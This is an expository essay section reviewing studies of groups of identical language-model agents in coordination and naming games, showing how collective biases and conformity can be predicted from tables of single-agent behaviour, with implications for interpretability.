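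### Identical agents that talk to each other

A group of language-model agents resembles a cellular automaton more closely than a single transformer does. Every agent can be a copy of one model with the same fixed weights, and each responds only to the messages it receives. *Cognitive Cells* (Ferreira, 2026) proposes studying small language models as if they were the cells of an automaton, keeping the model fixed and changing only the number of copies and how they communicate.

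Ferreira also notes that a cell in the Game of Life can do nothing useful alone, so anything a pattern achieves comes from the arrangement. But a language model can solve problems by itself, so a group's success may come from pooling separate answers. In his experiments, with models of 1.5 and 3 billion weights, letting the agents debate or revise each other's work did no better than a simple vote using the same amount of computation. Communication did help when the evidence was too long to fit in any one agent's memory. Whether a group could solve such tasks depended on how well a single agent could pass on several facts, which he had measured beforehand.

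The best-known evidence for something new at the level of the group comes from Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*. They used groups of 24 agents, all copies of the same model, and repeated the experiment with four models. The game went as follows:

1. The program picked two agents at random and showed each a list of ten letters in random order.
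2. Each agent chose a letter. If the two letters matched, both agents gained 100 points. Otherwise both lost 50.
3. Each agent's prompt included its last five interactions: its own choice, its partner's choice and the result. It did not mention that the agent belonged to a group.

Every group settled on one letter, although no agent had an incentive to bring about general agreement. Some letters won far more often than others, even though all were equally good. To find out why, Ashery and colleagues reduced the choice to two letters, Q and M. When an agent had no memory of earlier rounds, none of the four models showed a statistically significant preference in 5,000 to 10,000 trials. Yet in 40 runs with each model, the groups favoured one of the letters.

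This looks like a bias that belongs to the group and to none of its members. But Ashery and colleagues also measured what a single agent does after one or two interactions, and there the bias is visible. Two of the possible memories are mirror images, in which the agent failed to match its partner twice and changed letters in between. An unbiased agent would be equally likely to return to its first letter in both cases. These are the results for Llama 3.1 70B:

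| First interaction | Second interaction | Chance of returning to the first letter |
|---|---|---|
| Played Q, partner played M | Played M, partner played Q | 45.1% |
| Played M, partner played Q | Played Q, partner played M | 84.8% |

The agent chooses M 56.3 per cent of the time on average across the eight most likely memories after two interactions. Nearly four-fifths of the excess over 50 per cent comes from this one pair. Agents that choose M more often meet other agents that have had success with it, so the advantage grows until the whole group uses M.

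The agents were therefore unbiased only when their memory was empty. With two letters and up to five remembered interactions, an agent can have 1,365 different memories, and the first test covered only one of them, which is like checking a single entry of a rule table. Ashery and colleagues write that the collective bias is "not easily deducible" from isolated agents, which is a weaker claim than saying it cannot be deduced.

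Barrie and Tornberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM Behaviors are Observationally Equivalent to Data Leakage*, found that the models recognise this kind of coordination game, and argue instead that the agents reproduce conventions from their training data. This could explain why the agents coordinate so readily. It less obviously explains a preference for M over Q, since knowing the game gives no reason to choose either letter.

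### From one agent to the group

The same three researchers, joined by Romualdo Pastor-Satorras, extended the result in Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*. Because the team is largely the same, the study is not an independent replication. The researchers gave each of four models every possible memory, recorded the probability that it would choose each of two words, and stored the results in a table. They then simulated groups from the table, without running the language models again. The simulations closely matched groups of real agents.

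In experiments with eleven pairs of words, groups could strengthen a preference that single agents already had, create one where there had been none, or reverse it. For example, Llama agents with no memory preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more favoured "gay". For "her" and "his", individual agents from all four models started with almost the same tendencies, yet groups of agents from two of the models settled on "her" and groups from the other two settled on "his". A simpler theory, in which each agent has the same bias whatever it remembers, predicts only the strengthening.

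Larger groups were more predictable. Above a certain size, every group that reached agreement chose the same word. That size ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. Flint and colleagues' 2025 preprint gives an equation for very large groups:

dx(k)/dt = −x(k) + Σ(i, j) x(i) x(j) P(k | i, j)

Here x(k) is the share of agents with memory k, and P(k | i, j) is the chance that an agent with memory i has memory k after meeting an agent with memory j. The first term counts agents whose memory changes from k, and the sum counts those whose memory becomes k. P follows from the stored table. The team could work out where large groups would end up by checking which states of agreement are stable under this equation.

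Here, a description of the parts is clearly enough to explain the whole, because the group's behaviour can be calculated from the equation and a table describing one agent. This requires the table to cover the agent's response to every situation it could meet, and the agents to mix at random. Random mixing makes it much easier to get from the individual to the group than it is for cells with fixed neighbours.

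An independent group obtained a similar result in a different setting. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, repeatedly told an agent what all the others thought about a question with two sides and asked for its own opinion. They tested nine models on 100 pairs of opinions. In almost all cases, one formula fitted the probability that an agent would choose the first opinion:

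P(m) = ½ {tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}

The group's current opinion, m, runs from −1 (everyone holds the second opinion) to 1 (everyone holds the first). β measures how strongly the agent follows the majority, and h is the agent's own bias.

Suppose β is 2 and the bias h is 0.1. In an evenly divided group, an agent chooses the first opinion about 60 per cent of the time. If 95 per cent of the group holds the second opinion, the agent chooses the first only about 4 per cent of the time. The group therefore stays with the second opinion, although most of its members would have chosen the first from an even start. With a bias of 0.4, the same group would drift to the first opinion. For β = 2, the outcome changes at a bias of about 0.27.

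De Marzo and colleagues tested the boundary by starting groups on the wrong side, using 20 pairs of opinions for each model. The boundary correctly separated the groups that stayed there from those that recovered. They also added 35 agents that never changed their minds to a group of 50, then removed them. On one question, the group kept the opinion that the temporary members had imposed. No agent remembered those members, so their influence survived only in the current distribution of opinions. Explaining the group's behaviour therefore requires a description of its current state as well as its agents, just as explaining a cellular automaton's behaviour requires its configuration as well as its rule table.

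A model's individual tendencies also predict its influence in mixed groups. *Who Is the Influencer?* (2026) reports that when different models play a naming game, the group adopts the stronger model's convention. Language models tend to repeat the majority choice in their memory, and larger models do so more strongly.

A compact account of the agents does not always work so well. De Nobili, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games*, studied a game in which one agent proposes a word and the other answers yes or no. After a yes, both drop all their other words. After a no, the listener adds the word to its list if it is new. The theory predicts that a group moves towards agreement if 3π − 2φ − 1 is above zero, where π is the measured chance of a yes when the listener already has the word and φ is the measured chance of a yes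 when it does not.

For Microsoft's Phi-3 model with almost no randomness in its answers, π was about 0.75 and φ close to 0, so the result is 1.25 and the group should agree. But after 175,000 steps, groups of 150 agents still had not agreed, and each agent had more than 30 words on its list. With much more randomness, π was about 0.30 and φ about 0.04, which gives −0.18, yet the agents had only about one word each within roughly 10,000 steps. These cases do not refute the condition, because it describes competition between two words in a very large group. But the two rates leave out how many words the agents have accumulated, which De Nobili and colleagues found strongly affects the speed of agreement.

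### The version that survives

These results contradict the strong version. Flint and colleagues reproduced the behaviour of groups from a table describing one agent, and De Marzo and colleagues predicted from two numbers which groups would get stuck. A defender could reply that such a table describes more than the parts, because an agent's response to other agents is a fact about their interaction. But by that standard, a rule-table entry doesn't describe only a part either, since it gives a cell's response to its neighbours, and the same applies to a neuron's weight. The strong version would then be true only because no result could contradict it.

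Some critics of interpretability argue that the behaviour of an AI system acting in the world for a long time may be computationally irreducible. Even if its exact actions are irreducible, people may still be able to make coarser predictions, such as which of two opinions a group will settle on, and these are often the predictions they most need.

The weak version of the argument survives all the objections. It does not depend on a close resemblance between automata and transformers, and it applies to features and circuits as much as to single neurons. In the successful cases, researchers made a further inference from the parts to the whole and then checked it. Hordijk and colleagues compared the particle models' scores with the rules' real scores, and Flint and colleagues compared their stored tables with real agents. Testing each agent's first choice would have wrongly suggested that the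 groups had no preference, since agents with no measurable preference formed groups that had one.

Taking the extra step by listing every case can quickly become impractical. Flint and colleagues could store an agent's response to all 1,365 possible memories because there were only two words to choose from. In the original game with ten letters, each remembered interaction has 100 possible combinations of choices, so there are more than 10 billion possible memories of up to five interactions.
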